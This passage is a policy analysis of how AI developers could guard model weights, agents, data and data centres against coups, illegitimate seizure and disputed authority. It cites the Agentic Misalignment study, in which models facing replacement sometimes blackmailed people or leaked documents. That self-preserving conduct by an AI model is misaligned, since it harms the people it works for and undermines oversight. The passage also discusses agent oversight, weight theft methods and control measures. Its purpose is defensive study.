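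Anthropic answered that it had no hidden switch for turning Claude off remotely. It also argued that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying from it, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson agreed with much of this. She read the law as covering deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the minister's demands and being officially labeled a security threat.

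For a project preparing for a self-coup, Henderson's warning matters more than who won. Training a model to refuse illegal orders also shapes what it will do for the military. The majority treated a developer's ability to shape the model's behavior as a risk, so a company could lose its contracts for building a safeguard against a coup. But the government's concern is also reasonable, because a company that can disable a military system during a lawful war has a power that voters never gave it. One answer is to write the limits into law or the original contract and let a court decide when they apply, so that neither the minister nor the company can change them alone.

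The case also shows that courts can be slow to help. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and it ruled almost seven months after Hegseth's decision. Lawfare explains that the law normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, but the Pentagon claimed urgency and skipped these steps. The judges held that any error was harmless because the company got a hearing later. In a crisis that lasts three days, a later hearing would not stop anyone from copying the weights.

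On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

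### What companies tell their models to do

An order to an AI project may go straight to a model, which has to respond before any lawyer sees the order. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the document Anthropic uses in training Claude, asks the model to put human oversight, narrowly defined, above its other ethical principles for now. Claude should not undermine properly authorised people who tell it to stop, but it doesn't owe blind obedience to anyone, including Anthropic, or any obedience to someone who has merely gained control of its weights or training.

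Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that its chain of authority is compromised, for example because the people running it stole it. Even then, it should not lie, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown. It should also refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse an illegal order.

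This combination is sensible for a crisis. A passive model does no work for a usurper, and if it has misjudged what is happening, its mistake is easy to reverse. A model that fought back could do great damage because of a forged message. Passivity can still be exploited, because anyone who convinces Claude that thieves have taken it over can stop it working for its rightful users. The document also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A model built for soldiers or spies could be one of these.

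OpenAI relies more on a ranking of instructions. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, ranks the company's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. The document also commits OpenAI not to let its models be used for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. OpenAI says it doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because it would then be judging morality on a very broad scale.

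In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The update puts more weight on judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. Whether to follow an order from a president whose term may have ended is one such case.

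A model that follows a ranking of whose orders take priority is easier to predict than one that judges legitimacy for itself, and harder for a persuasive user to sway. But the ranking protects the public only while the right people are at the top. Someone who captured the company could rewrite the highest rules, though they could also retrain a model that had learned to judge for itself.

There is little evidence that models follow these documents under pressure. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), the closest well-known test, placed 16 models in simulated companies whose leaders planned to replace the model or had adopted goals that conflicted with its instructions. Models from every developer tested sometimes used blackmail or leaked documents. Those models are now old, and the scenarios left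 them few other options, but the result suggests that a change of leadership can itself provoke bad behaviour.

A more useful test would simulate a disputed succession. Researchers could send a model genuine orders from a suspended government, forged orders in the name of the lawful one, and a false report that someone had stolen the weights. They would need to count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful obedience, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test that counted only wrongful obedience.

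### Who decides what is legitimate

All of these rules require someone to decide who holds lawful authority. If the company decides, a few executives gain a veto over the state. Writers in Lawfare object that Anthropic uses the language of public law for a corporate product over which it keeps the final say. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, says the constitution will need to change but leaves open who is in charge of changing it.

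If the model decides whose orders to follow, its decision depends on the information it receives. A model inside a data centre can't check whether a president is ill or under arrest, and plotters can control the news that reaches it.

A better approach is for the company to choose in advance which outside bodies it will listen to, and publish the list. In most democracies, these would be the legislature and the highest court. Staff could then check whether the legislature can meet and how it has voted, whether a court has ruled, and whether anyone independent has seen the leader. In South Korea in December 2024, the assembly's vote would have settled the matter within hours. In August 1991, the plotters claimed that Gorbachev was ill but let nobody check, which was a strong reason to doubt them.

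This approach fails if a leader has already captured the courts and the legislature. Outside bodies may also disagree for months. When the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states gave custody of the strategic nuclear weapons to a temporary joint command, which had no power to launch them. An AI project could similarly give a trustee part of the key to the weights without the ability to run the model. Sokov sees a danger in such arrangements, because the Soviet custodians gained some independence, and the longer the uncertainty lasts, the more likely it is that every claimant loses control. A trustee's powers should therefore expire on a fixed date unless a court renews them.

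### Systems that are already running

While people argue about authority, a project's AI systems continue with whatever they were doing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates that public models working alone succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to about 27 hours. A model may work much faster than that. At ten times the speed, a single copy could attempt about 26 such tasks in a three-day crisis. It would fail at roughly half of them, and nobody would be checking which ones.

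Large AI projects run many copies of an AI at once. Pistillo and colleagues reported roughly 30,000 agents at Anthropic, which together would work 2.16 million hours over 72 hours. If each agent worked only at human speed, that would equal a year's work by more than 1,000 people. Even in a normal week, people there read very few of the records that automated monitors flag, and in a crisis they might read none.

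A project can let its systems continue, pause them, or give them permissions that lapse unless someone renews them.

| Choice | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The public keeps its services | Work goes on without oversight, possibly for a usurper |
| Pause | Mistakes and misuse stop quickly | Someone must give the order, and users lose services |
| Let permissions lapse | Systems stop even if every overseer is missing | Plotters can stop the systems by blocking renewal |

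Permissions that lapse unless renewed are the best default for research agents and for any system that can change code, spend money or access the weights. If permissions last 24 hours and a crisis starts at a random moment, agents work unsupervised for 12 hours on average and 24 at most. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly requires every period of autonomous work to have a time by which the model stops unless the user approves more. The project should enforce the limit by cutting off access from outside the model, so that the limit doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

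This reverses the Soviet rule, under which Gorbachev's subordinates gained power when he could no longer be reached. When a permission lapses, everyone's power shrinks. Plotters could still cut communications to force a shutdown, so services that hospitals or emergency workers rely on need a different rule. These services can keep running on a fixed version of the model, without training, new tools or access to other systems.

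The strongest argument for continuing to work is that stopping is dangerous in some places. Russian troops seized the Chernobyl nuclear site in Ukraine on 24 February 2022, trapping about 210 technical staff and guards. Most worked for nearly four weeks before a partial change of shift on 20 March. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors, warned that exhausted people under armed guard could not make safety decisions free of pressure. The agency also stopped receiving data from its remote monitoring equipment at the site, and the site lost outside power for several days.

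The staff kept the site safe, but they had little choice, because someone has to look after spent nuclear fuel no matter who controls the building. Most AI work can stop without such danger, so an AI company has much less reason to ask its employees to keep working for an occupier. If employees do stay, the company should treat any approval they give as invalid, even if they use the correct password. Permissions that expire automatically protect them further, provided that renewal requires a signature from outside the occupied area. Soldiers would then gain nothing by threatening the staff, who could truthfully tell them so.

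## Protecting model weights and sensitive data

Expiring permissions can stop an AI system from working for people who seize a project, but they have no effect on a stolen copy of the model weights. A thief can run the model on other chips without monitoring and retrain it to drop its safeguards. The weights therefore need separate protection, most of which takes too long to set up once a crisis has begun.

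### Why weights are harder to guard than a bomb

A careful inventory can reveal a theft of nuclear material because the owner has less of it afterward, but inventories are often poor. *Beyond Crises*, Bunn's chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais's book, reports that the US government could not account for 2.8 tons of plutonium and 3.2 tons of highly enriched uranium. Bunn thinks it very likely that nobody stole any of it, but the records are too weak to be sure. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner can detect the copying only from logs of who read the file. During a coup, the thief may control those logs. The owner also can't be sure of getting every copy back, because police who recover a stolen disk can't tell how many times the thief copied it.

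Someone who steals a model's weights also avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it, which is far cheaper. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites an estimate that Google spent nearly $200 million training Gemini Ultra. Running a large model at that time cost less than half a cent per 750 words.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public cases of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models were from Meta and Mistral, and both appear to have been leaked by someone with permission to use a copy. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because sophisticated intruders usually go unnoticed for years.

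### How upheaval defeats ordinary security

Most security measures are designed to stop attackers who have to hide. Locks and alarms delay intruders until the police arrive, which may not help in a coup if the police are taking part. On the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND includes "military takeover" in its list of 38 ways to steal weights, but says it would have enormous consequences for the attacker because it would probably provoke retaliation. That gives a foreign army good reason to hold back, but a government that sends soldiers into a data centre on its own territory has much less to fear.

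Seizing model weights may not require soldiers. A company that would resist hackers will usually comply with an official who has a warrant, and under emergency rule officials can issue the warrant themselves. Company leaders may also cooperate secretly, which RAND lists as a separate danger.

A hostile government can also coerce staff by threatening their families. RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their relatives. Even a loyal engineer with security training may give up a password to save a child. It is safer to ensure that no employee acting alone can provide access to the model weights or sensitive data.

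The record of nuclear thefts is a reason not to focus only on crises. Bunn says none of the about 20 well-documented thefts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium took place in the midst of political turmoil, and blames complacency. But several of the largest happened in Russia between 1992 and 1995, soon after the Soviet state collapsed. These thefts suggest that the months and years after an upheaval can be as dangerous as the upheaval itself, because guards and budgets are weaker and people have stopped paying attention.

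### Security levels and what developers claim

Developers and governments usually describe the security of weights on a five-level scale that RAND drew up after interviewing 32 experts. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password, basic access controls |
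| SL2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, tighter limits on access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, no back-up way to recover a lost key |

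In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet achieve SL5. A non-profit task force of engineers and security specialists now hopes to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of the task force's standard. It is designed for attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The goal is for a company to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is far too slow for a company that waits until a coup has begun.

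Companies say little in public about the level they have reached. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which matches SL3, while others have made no public commitment. A newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, but this is an outsider's estimate. The article also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor. Unauthorised use of a model is much less serious than theft of its weights, because the company can cut off access.

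In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says it hopes to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, but can't promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. By October 2026 it had built prototypes of research systems with no outside connection, but had not concentrated on pairing them with matching physical security. In May it had doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years.

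Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could automate AI research or replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons. The company says it cannot commit to this unilaterally. For models that automate research, the policy also recommends controls on every insider, including the chief executive. A nuclear case from the 1960s supports that recommendation. Bunn thinks the senior managers of a Pennsylvania plant probably stole a large amount of highly enriched uranium for Israel, and a security system that exempted managers from its controls could not have stopped such a theft.

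RAND designed none of its five security levels around a hostile home government. In most of its analysis of state attackers, RAND assumes a foreign country is trying to steal weights secretly. It also warns that companies will find security significantly harder where a country's intelligence services use state power at home. Thiergart and colleagues define attackers by skill and budget, and don't treat a project's own government as a separate case.

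RAND thinks SL5 will probably require assistance from national security agencies, and Thiergart and colleagues suspect that private companies can't vet staff thoroughly enough without government help. The strongest protection against foreign spies may therefore involve giving a project's own government detailed files on everyone who can reach the weights. This tradeoff is worthwhile while the government is lawful, but in a self-coup, the leader would already have a list of people to threaten.

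### Splitting the key

A project can encrypt the weights, making them useless without a key, and split the key among several people to reduce what any one of them can give up. With n holders, any k of them can rebuild the key, but fewer than k learn nothing about it.

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key among several holders. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through one point. Suppose the key is the height at which a secret line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the key, but one alone can't. To require three holders, the project uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and to require k holders, it uses a curve of degree k − 1. Real systems use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like the hours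 on a clock, so that fewer than k points reveal nothing about the key.

Splitting a file's decryption key so that three shares are needed to rebuild it is stronger protection than a rule that three officials must sign, because whoever controls the computers can ignore a rule. Soldiers who have only two of the shares still can't decrypt the file.

The project then has to choose k. Suppose there are five holders, each with a 30% chance of being coerced and, separately, a 30% chance of being unreachable. If each holder's fate is independent, the chance that plotters can coerce at least k holders is

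P = Σ C(5, i) × 0.3^i × 0.7^(5 − i), summed from i = k to 5,

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from five. For k = 3, this is 13.2% + 2.8% + 0.2%, or about 16%. A lockout happens when so many holders are unreachable that the rightful owners can't open the file.

| Shares needed, out of five | Chance of seizure | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 47% | 3% |
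| 3 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 3% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 83% |

These numbers illustrate the always/never dilemma. A threshold of four is usually the better choice for an archived copy, as it is for orders to move the weights. But a lockout can be permanent if holders die or destroy their shares. Adding holders reduces the risks of both seizure and lockout. With nine holders and five shares needed, each risk is about 10%.

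These figures are much too optimistic if all the holders live in one country, because the same coup threatens all of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that plotters take control of the country. If they do, each holder has a 90% chance of being coerced, and if they don't, each has a 15% chance. Each holder's overall risk of coercion is still 30%. But if four of the five shares are needed, the chance of seizure rises from 3% to 19%, and requiring all five lowers it only to 12%.

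Spreading the holders across countries works better than raising k. A project could place two holders in one country, two in another and one in a third, and require three shares to open the file. Plotters who take over any one country then get at most two shares, and the holders elsewhere can still open the file. The split should depend on where each holder can be hurt, so someone who lives in Toronto but has parents in the capital should count as a holder in the capital.

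A split key protects only encrypted copies. A model has to be decrypted inside the chips that run it, so the copies serving customers are more exposed than the archived ones. Some chips can keep the weights encrypted whenever they are outside the chip, but Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial versions are not meant to withstand physical attack. Cutting the power clears most of the chips' memory, although skilled attackers can freeze some kinds of memory and read what remains.

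Forgotten copies are another weakness. According to *Security*, an undated talk on protecting weights, developers sometimes still keep them on researchers' laptops. Anyone who seizes one of those laptops can get the weights without the key or its holders. Rebuilding the key is also dangerous, because whoever controls the computer that combines the shares could keep a copy of the key. A sealed device that decrypts the weights and never releases the key reduces this risk.

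### Copies abroad, deletion and slow storage

A project also has to decide where to keep the encrypted files and what to do with them in an emergency.

An encrypted copy abroad protects the rightful owners from losing the model if usurpers destroy or lock the original, but it doesn't stop the usurpers from using the original. The holders of the key should live outside the country where the copy is stored, or that country's government will effectively have custody of the model. The project should arrange the copy openly and well before a crisis, with the home government's permission where export rules require it.

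Deleting a copy of the model weights or sensitive data keeps it from anyone who seizes the building. The quickest way is to destroy the encryption key, which takes a moment, whereas overwriting terabytes of data can take hours. This works only if the copy was encrypted with that key and nobody kept a spare. RAND's SL5 measures rule out spare keys, so nobody can undo the deletion, but nobody can recover the copy if the key is lost by accident either.

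Staff should not take irreversible steps, such as deleting the last copy of the model's weights, while authority is in dispute. Retraining could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and investigators would lose their best evidence if someone had planted a secret loyalty in the model. But if the project has recently checked that a good copy exists abroad, staff can safely be allowed to destroy the copy at home when soldiers are about to seize it, because the loss can be undone later. Even so, usurpers who hold the chips, the training data and the researchers can train the model again, so deletion mainly delays them.

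Slow-opening storage is another way to gain time. A vault might release its contents only 14 days after a request, and alert several outside bodies immediately so that they can cancel the request. The South Korean self-coup of 2024 and the Soviet coup of 1991 both ended before a request made on their first day would have opened such a vault.

Limits on data speed have a similar effect. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a thief needs more than three days to send it over any connection slower than about 31 megabits per second. At one megabit per second, the transfer takes about 93 days. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit around the machines that hold the weights, so that it still works if the software fails. RAND's experts argued heatedly about the idea. Some thought it extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to normal work. In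 a coup, soldiers can carry the disks out of the building, so the limit is useful only if the disks are encrypted.

Each of these measures gives someone a power that they could misuse.

| Measure | What it protects against | Who might abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted copy abroad | Loss of the original | The host government, or executives escaping lawful oversight |
| Deletion | Use of a copy at a captured site | Insiders destroying evidence, or plotters disarming the defenders |
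| Slow-opening storage | Theft during a short coup | Plotters who file the request early, or a company stalling inspectors |

Slow storage is the easiest of the three measures to justify, because a mistake only causes a delay. It suits archived copies, and lawful inspectors can test a running model while they wait for an archived one. It does not protect against a successful coup, because the new rulers can wait out the 14-day delay. A project that fears a lasting takeover needs a copy abroad and the ability to delete the one at home.

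### Biometric records in Afghanistan

An AI project also holds information about people, and the harm to them can be more immediate. Before the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the United States and its allies had spent years helping to build Afghan databases of fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. They wanted to keep insurgents out of the army and stop commanders from drawing pay for soldiers who didn't exist.

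MIT Technology Review reported that the Afghan government's own databases were a greater danger than the American military's handheld scanners, some of which the Taliban had captured and which early news coverage had focused on. One database, used to pay the army and police, had about half a million records. Each record had at least 40 items of information, including the names of relatives and of two tribal elders who had vouched for the recruit. A person familiar with the system knew of no policy for deleting records, even in the event of a Taliban takeover.

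There is little evidence about how the Taliban have used the records. Human Rights Watch reported in March 2022 that the Taliban controlled several of these systems, and described a former military commander whose captors had scanned his fingerprints and irises. But the Taliban also had informants and paper files, and nobody has published a reliable count of the people they found through the databases. The devices spread beyond the Taliban too. In 2022, German security researchers bought a used American scanner on eBay for $68 and found records of 2,632 people on it.

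An AI project's sensitive records include users' conversations, staff files and safety logs. A new ruler could search the conversations for journalists, dissidents or officials planning to resist. Users can't change what they have told a chatbot the way they can change a stolen password. The safest approach is to delete personal data routinely, so that there is little to destroy in an emergency.

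That conflicts with the need for records that catch wrongdoing. Anthropic wants what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, with central records of all its critical AI development and AI systems that search them for insider threats. These records could expose someone planting a secret loyalty in a model, but a usurper could also use them, like a log of disputed orders, to find people to punish. A project can encrypt the names with a key split among several people and delete ordinary users' conversations much sooner than other records.

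### Pakistan's nuclear files

Encryption can't protect what people know. Techniques for building better models are spread across code, documents and researchers' memories, and some can leak in a short conversation or a glance at a screen, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). Similarly, Pakistan kept its nuclear documents safe through two sudden changes of leadership, but lost control of some of its nuclear scientists.

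In August 1988, a plane crash killed Pakistan's president and army chief, Zia-ul-Haq, and several senior officers. The new army chief, Mirza Aslam Beg, could have declared martial law but let the constitutional succession go ahead. Ghulam Ishaq Khan, the chairman of the Senate, became president. He had helped to run the nuclear programme since the 1970s and became its custodian, with the final say on all nuclear matters.

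Having one experienced custodian gave the programme continuity but weakened elected oversight. Benazir Bhutto, who became prime minister later that year, said that the president and the army never kept her fully informed. Beg denied this. In June 1989 Bhutto accepted a briefing on Pakistan's own programme from the director of the CIA, and after that the president and Beg were reluctant to share secrets with her.

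In July 1993, after months of conflict between Ishaq Khan and another prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, the army chief Abdul Waheed pressed both of them to resign. Ishaq Khan had kept the weapons programme's records until then. He didn't trust the interim government, so as he left office he gave Waheed responsibility for the programme and all its documents, which had never been in the army's headquarters before.

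Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, argues in Sokolski and Tertrais's book that the president turned out to be right, because the army was the country's most stable institution and Pakistan never came close to losing its arsenal. He accepts that the handover took oversight away from elected representatives. Khan used to work for the military body that manages the arsenal, so he may be inclined to judge the army's custody favorably.

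His own account includes strong evidence to the contrary. Between 1993 and 1999, the network run by A. Q. Khan, which had been buying nuclear technology for Pakistan, began selling it abroad. The scientists could go directly to the president, the prime minister or the army chief, and none of the three had final oversight of them. The army held the files, but it didn't gain full control over the people until several years after it set up a dedicated nuclear organisation in 1998.

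An AI company that gave its weights to the army during a crisis could likewise end up with well-guarded weights and researchers who answer to nobody. It would also have trouble getting the weights back. Ishaq Khan had to choose one successor as custodian during a political fight, and the army was the obvious choice because it was strong. If the president, the parliament and the supreme court had each held part of a key, he could have resigned without choosing a custodian.

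## Protecting chips and data centres

A developer can copy its model weights abroad or delete them within hours, but its chips stay in place when someone else takes over the territory. A coup can therefore give a new regime a data centre worth billions of dollars. How useful it is to the regime depends on how long the regime stays in power and what foreigners continue to supply.

### What a captured data centre is worth

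Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month once it reaches full capacity. At that rate, three days of computing are worth about $20 million and a full year about $2.4 billion. Plotters who hold the site for three days therefore gain little more computing power than a rich customer could have rented.

Plotters who seize a data centre may still be able to use what is already running there. If the weights are on the machines and a cooperative engineer is still logged in, they can immediately use the developer's own model, perhaps one that it doesn't sell to anyone. Without the weights, they can load an openly released model from a hard drive and use the chips for surveillance, propaganda or hacking. They would still need someone who knows how to operate the site, as well as a continuing supply of power and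 cooling.

Long-term use is much harder. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a host country still depends on foreign suppliers for chips and networking equipment, and that a local copy of a model falls behind without updates from its developer. Power equipment is also scarce. Buyers wait two to three years or more for large gas turbines, and one of the biggest manufacturers is sold out through 2028.

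| What captors need | For a few days | For several years |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights already on the machines, or an open model | New versions from a developer, or researchers of their own |
| Engineers | A few who cooperate or give in to threats | A full team that is willing to stay |
| Power and cooling | Whatever is already connected | Maintenance and replacement equipment |
| Spare parts | Almost none | A steady supply from abroad |
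| Software updates | None | Security fixes and support for new models |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the chips fail each year and the regime can't replace them. After three years, 73% still work. If new chips elsewhere double in performance every two years, the working chips provide only about 26% of the computing power of a new site of the same size. That is still a lot for a government that had none before, and smuggled parts or engineers from a friendly country would keep the chips running longer.

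The regime could also sell the chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that standalone chips such as Nvidia's H100 are small enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal. Or the regime could use the site to bargain, for example by offering to keep the service running in return for diplomatic recognition. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a country with even a single-digit share of the world's compute could do real economic damage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline.

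No coup is publicly known to have captured a large AI data centre, so these estimates are based on how such sites work in peacetime. They suggest that cutting off access to the weights matters most in the first hours, and that control over parts, updates and staff matters more later.

### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Brookings reports that the attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems damaged more equipment. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

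Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate groups of buildings, so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others working. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the strikes in Bahrain damaged several zones and effectively took the whole region offline. In the Emirates, AWS announced on 15 September that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the three zones. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* concludes that backup zones offer limited protection when an attack hits several sites in the same region.

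AWS customers had to move their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that six months after the strikes, AWS still gave no date for recovery and the UAE was considering underground data centres.

Iran's strikes on the data centres were wartime attacks by a foreign state, so they provide little evidence of what would happen in a coup. Iran wanted to put the sites out of action, whereas plotters would usually want them intact and could walk in through the front gate. The strikes show how easily a data centre breaks and how long it can stay broken, which matters if rival units fight nearby or the losing side decides to wreck the building. They don't show whether soldiers could operate a captured site or how its staff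 would behave.

Protection against one kind of upheaval may not help with another. Reinforced walls, underground halls and anti-drone jamming would not keep out the host country's own army. They are also expensive, and Brookings doubts that they would reliably stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones.

### Which work belongs in which country

Brookings treats physical damage as one of several risks of building data centres abroad. Another is that local law may let the host government demand data or order changes to how a site operates. A third is that the host gains influence over the developer and its home government once the developer relies on a site that would cost billions to replace. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns investors that a host state can change its rules on tax, energy or national security once the owner can no longer move the asset.

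Political upheaval can make each of these risks worse. A new regime inherits the old one's legal powers over the site and any influence gained from hosting it. The details depend on who controls access to the machines. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Beyond Chips* points out that contracts usually settle this, and the public rarely sees them.

Brookings argues that the useful question is which assets and kinds of work can go to which countries, and under what conditions. It hasn't answered this yet. Its August paper opens a nine-month project partly funded by Google's charitable arm.

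Developers can start by asking what someone who seized a data centre would gain from the work done there. Training the best models and using them for research create the most valuable secrets and don't need to happen near customers, so this work should stay in countries where courts and legislatures have a good chance of resisting a seizure. Riskier countries are better suited to serving customers, because nearby machines answer faster and the developer can choose a model whose loss would do limited harm. Hospitals and emergency services need a working copy of the model in their own country and another well outside the region.

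Customers in the Gulf also want the best models, and a site can't serve a model without holding its weights. A developer that sends only older models abroad may therefore lose business to one that sends its best models too.

Most of the world's compute is in the United States, so for a developer worried about a self-coup in Washington, placing some capacity in another stable democracy would reduce the risk, provided that someone other than the American parent company can operate it. Brookings writes mainly for the US government and treats American sites as safer than foreign ones, which they probably are against foreign spies and drones.

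### The case for building in the Gulf

In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build advanced AI data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. *If Compute is the New Oil*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the Iranian strikes, explains the attraction. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, a share forecast to triple by 2028. The Gulf states have cheap energy, plenty of capital and few regulatory obstacles, and Chinese companies may build there if American ones don't.

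Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree that the United States should work with the Gulf states but warn against relying heavily on them. They cite the region's ties to China, its governments' interest in AI surveillance and its limited electricity supply. Together, the Gulf states generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total.

In late 2025, the US approved exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one. CSIS reports that both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. G42 had earlier sold off Chinese technology under American pressure.

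These terms mainly address the risk that China will get the chips or access to them. They would offer much less protection in a coup, because new rulers could tell the company to stop reporting. Washington could respond by withholding new chips, parts and software, but that pressure would take months or years to work. War on the Rocks calls American leverage over Gulf data centres fragile, and *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says the partnerships will succeed only if the US keeps its leverage.

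Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have also proposed "digital embassies", where a foreign government or company would keep data and systems on their soil under its own country's law. This would help against an intrusive local regulator, but an embassy is safe only while the host enforces its immunity. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's new revolutionary government did not protect it.

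Future agreements could state what happens if someone takes power unlawfully. For example, deliveries of chips and remote technical support could stop automatically until both the US government and a named outside body agree to resume them. Officials then wouldn't have to decide under pressure whether to stop them. This would work less well in a Gulf monarchy, where the most likely upheaval is a change of ruler within the family. Washington might want to work with the new ruler straight away, and the company, its staff and its owners might barely change.

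### Checking where a chip is

Location verification lets a regulator or manufacturer check that a chip is roughly where it should be. In the best-developed method, a trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh question over the internet and times the round trip. The chip signs its answer with a secret key so that another machine can't reply for it.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If v is the speed of the signal and t the round-trip time, the chip's distance d from the landmark can be no more than

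d = v × t / 2.

A chip that replies to a landmark server in 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away, because the signal can't travel faster than light. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the realistic limit is 500 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Measurements from several landmark servers can narrow down the chip's location.

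IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found this method harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips. In September 2026, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concluded that a central system of this kind, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, would be the most robust option. It described the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and recommended that a certified third party run the landmarks. It also warned that location checks have significant shortcomings, which have received too little attention.

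In a coup, the main shortcoming of location checks is that they show where a chip is but not who controls it. A captured data centre would pass, because its chips haven't moved. If the new regime disconnected the site from the internet, the chips would stop responding, but a power cut would have the same effect. The checks become more useful later, if looters or officials start to sell the chips abroad.

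### Where US law stands

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, these could include regular location checks, and exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

In March 2026, the semiconductor industry's main trade body, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review.

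*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The bill was not yet law when a senior House Republican released its full text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on the bill the same week.

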